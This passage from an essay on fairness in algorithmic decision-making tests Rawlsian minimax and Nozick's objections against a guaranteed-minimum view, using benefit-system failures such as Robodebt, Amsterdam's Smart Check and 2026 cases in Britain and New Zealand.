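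This proposal is convincing when one person's gain need not be another's loss, as with accurate diagnosis. It cannot avoid a conflict over 60 training places, because a higher selection rate for group B leaves fewer places for group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that some levelling down is justified when resources are scarce. A college that has lavishly funded men's sport, for example, may have to cut that budget to fund women's sport fairly.

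They also accept that a temporary loss for everyone can be a useful protest. When opponents of same-sex marriage sued Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled the law. It was trying to extend marriage to same-sex couples, whereas the city of Jackson, Mississippi, had closed its public swimming pools to everyone to avoid integrating them.

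### Whether Rawls's principles apply to an algorithm

Computer scientists often cite Rawls in support of minimax, although his principles apply to a society's basic structure and not to each decision within it. Rigobon concedes that treating minimax as Rawlsian greatly simplifies Rawls's theory, and has to assume that society already secures basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

The two rules also protect different people. Rawls's least advantaged are those with the smallest share of primary goods, while the worst-off group under minimax is the one the model predicts least accurately. A bank's fraud detector might be least accurate for wealthy people who travel constantly, and minimax training would then improve the service for them first.

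An algorithm can satisfy a fairness criterion and still violate Rawls's first principle. Arif Khan and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that infers disability from social media rather than using it as an input. Disabled people might then avoid support groups or stop writing about their condition, so the system would restrict their freedom of speech and association regardless of its selection rates.

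Nozick denied that Rawls could confine his principles to the basic structure. He thought people judge small situations more reliably than whole societies, and that a correct principle of justice should hold in both. Applied to a family, the difference principle would mean spending everything on the least talented child and holding the others back unless their success also helped that child. Nozick argued that a family would not do this, and he asked what feature of a whole society makes the principle right there if it is wrong for a family.

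The only reason Nozick could find to exclude small cases was that they already contain particular entitlements, which Rawls's principles are supposed to explain. But this reason assumes that no entitlements are fundamental, which is what Nozick and Rawls disagreed about.

The choice between Model 1 and Model 2 counts against the difference principle under Nozick's test. Most people would probably not accept 90 more errors in one group to prevent 10 in another, unless they knew that the 10 were far more serious. A follower of Rawls can answer that the basic structure is special because it shapes people's prospects from birth and is hard to leave. This answer has some force for a single company, whose mistakes are usually easier to escape, but it is weaker for a benefit system, which is part of the basic structure and has no competitors.

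Nozick also noticed that the difference principle can make the just arrangement for some people depend on whether others are present. Suppose a small group C has an error rate of 30 per cent under all three models, so the highest group rate is 30 per cent whichever model the agency picks. If the agency breaks the tie by choosing the lowest overall error, as Diana and colleagues suggest, it now chooses Model 1. Adding people whom the choice does not affect has changed how the agency treats groups A and B. With a ceiling of 22 per cent, none of the models would be acceptable, because group C's error rate is above the ceiling under all of them.

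A guaranteed minimum fits Nozick's family example better than the difference principle does. Parents who refuse to hold back a gifted child would still make sure that all their children have enough to eat before paying for anyone's music lessons. But it doesn't follow that every institution must secure a minimum. A bank that refuses a loan to a poor applicant who could not repay it has not failed in the way that parents who let a child go hungry have.

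If the tax and benefit system provides the minimum, through a separate transfer branch as Rawls proposed, an employer or bank may choose the applicants who are likely to do well. This division usually helps the poor more, too. For example, the 10 applicants who would not complete the course would benefit from an allowance but not from a place on it.

This division of responsibility depends on benefits actually reaching people. Where they don't, rejection by an employer can mean destitution, and it is harder to argue that the employer's algorithm need only be accurate. A payment also can't replace everything that algorithms help to allocate. Money does not restore the liberty of a defendant whom a court wrongly detains, or cure a cancer that a screening system missed a year ago.

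### When the benefit system makes the mistake

If the benefit system is responsible for providing the guaranteed minimum, the algorithms that matter most to that minimum are those that decide who receives benefits and who has to repay them. A mistake in these decisions can directly take someone below the minimum. Suppose a system wrongly stops payments to 1 per cent of recipients in every group. Its error rates are equal across groups, but with 100,000 recipients it leaves 1,000 people without money they were counting on.

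Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how a simple calculation can do this. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claim benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income. The government expected people like her to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old.

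In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Averaging income gives accurate results for people with steady wages but wrong results for people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits. A test that compared error rates by sex or race could have missed this problem completely.

Amsterdam tried to design a fairer system, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved closer examination. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the model used 15 characteristics of each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age. An early version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals, so the developers changed the weights of cases in the training data, which largely closed the gap.

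In a live pilot in 2023, the bias returned in a different form, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at identifying problem cases, and the city abandoned it. The pilot suggests that equal error rates in historical data may not hold for new applicants. But a flag led to an investigation by a person, not an automatic refusal, so a wrongly flagged applicant could still get the benefit. A supporter of the floor would care more about whether applicants have anything to live on while they wait.

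Recent failures have come as much from missing safeguards as from predictions. In Britain in 2026, the National Audit Office examined an anti-fraud scheme run by the tax authority, HMRC. According to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*, 23,000 families wrongly lost child benefit after data falsely indicated that they had emigrated. HMRC, which was short of experienced staff, had removed a check against payroll records, where recent wages would have been good evidence that a parent still lived in the country. Each wrongly stopped payment adds the same amount to an error rate, even though losing it may be a nuisance to one family and push another below the guaranteed minimum.

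In New Zealand, a law that took effect in March 2026 requires the Ministry of Social Development to review about 330,000 people's payments each year. The ministry suspends assistance for anyone who does not return a form in time. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) reports that the government planned to automate parts of these reviews to free up staff. Some people then lost payments because staff could not keep up with the paperwork.

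Thousands of pensioners and veterans also lost a payment that helps with winter heating, because the law did not exempt it from suspension. News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026) says an employee asked about the problem on 30 April, two days after the season's payments began, but senior leaders did not learn its full extent until 13 August. The ministry's review found payment errors of $2.5 million, according to Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*. A more accurate model would not have helped, because the fault was in the rule for when to stop payments.

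That rule matters a great deal when officials are unsure who is entitled to benefits. Suppose a system flags 1,000 recipients, 900 of whom are entitled to their $300 a week, and officials need four weeks to check them all. If payments stop during the check, the entitled recipients go without $1,080,000 in total, and repaying them later does not undo four weeks without money for food or rent. If payments continue, the state gives $120,000 to people who are not entitled to it, and may recover some of it later.

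If only 100 of the 1,000 are entitled, the sums are reversed. Continuing to pay costs $1,080,000 in wrong payments, while stopping would deprive entitled people of $120,000. A government could then reasonably reduce each payment, as long as every recipient stays above the floor until someone has checked their entitlement.
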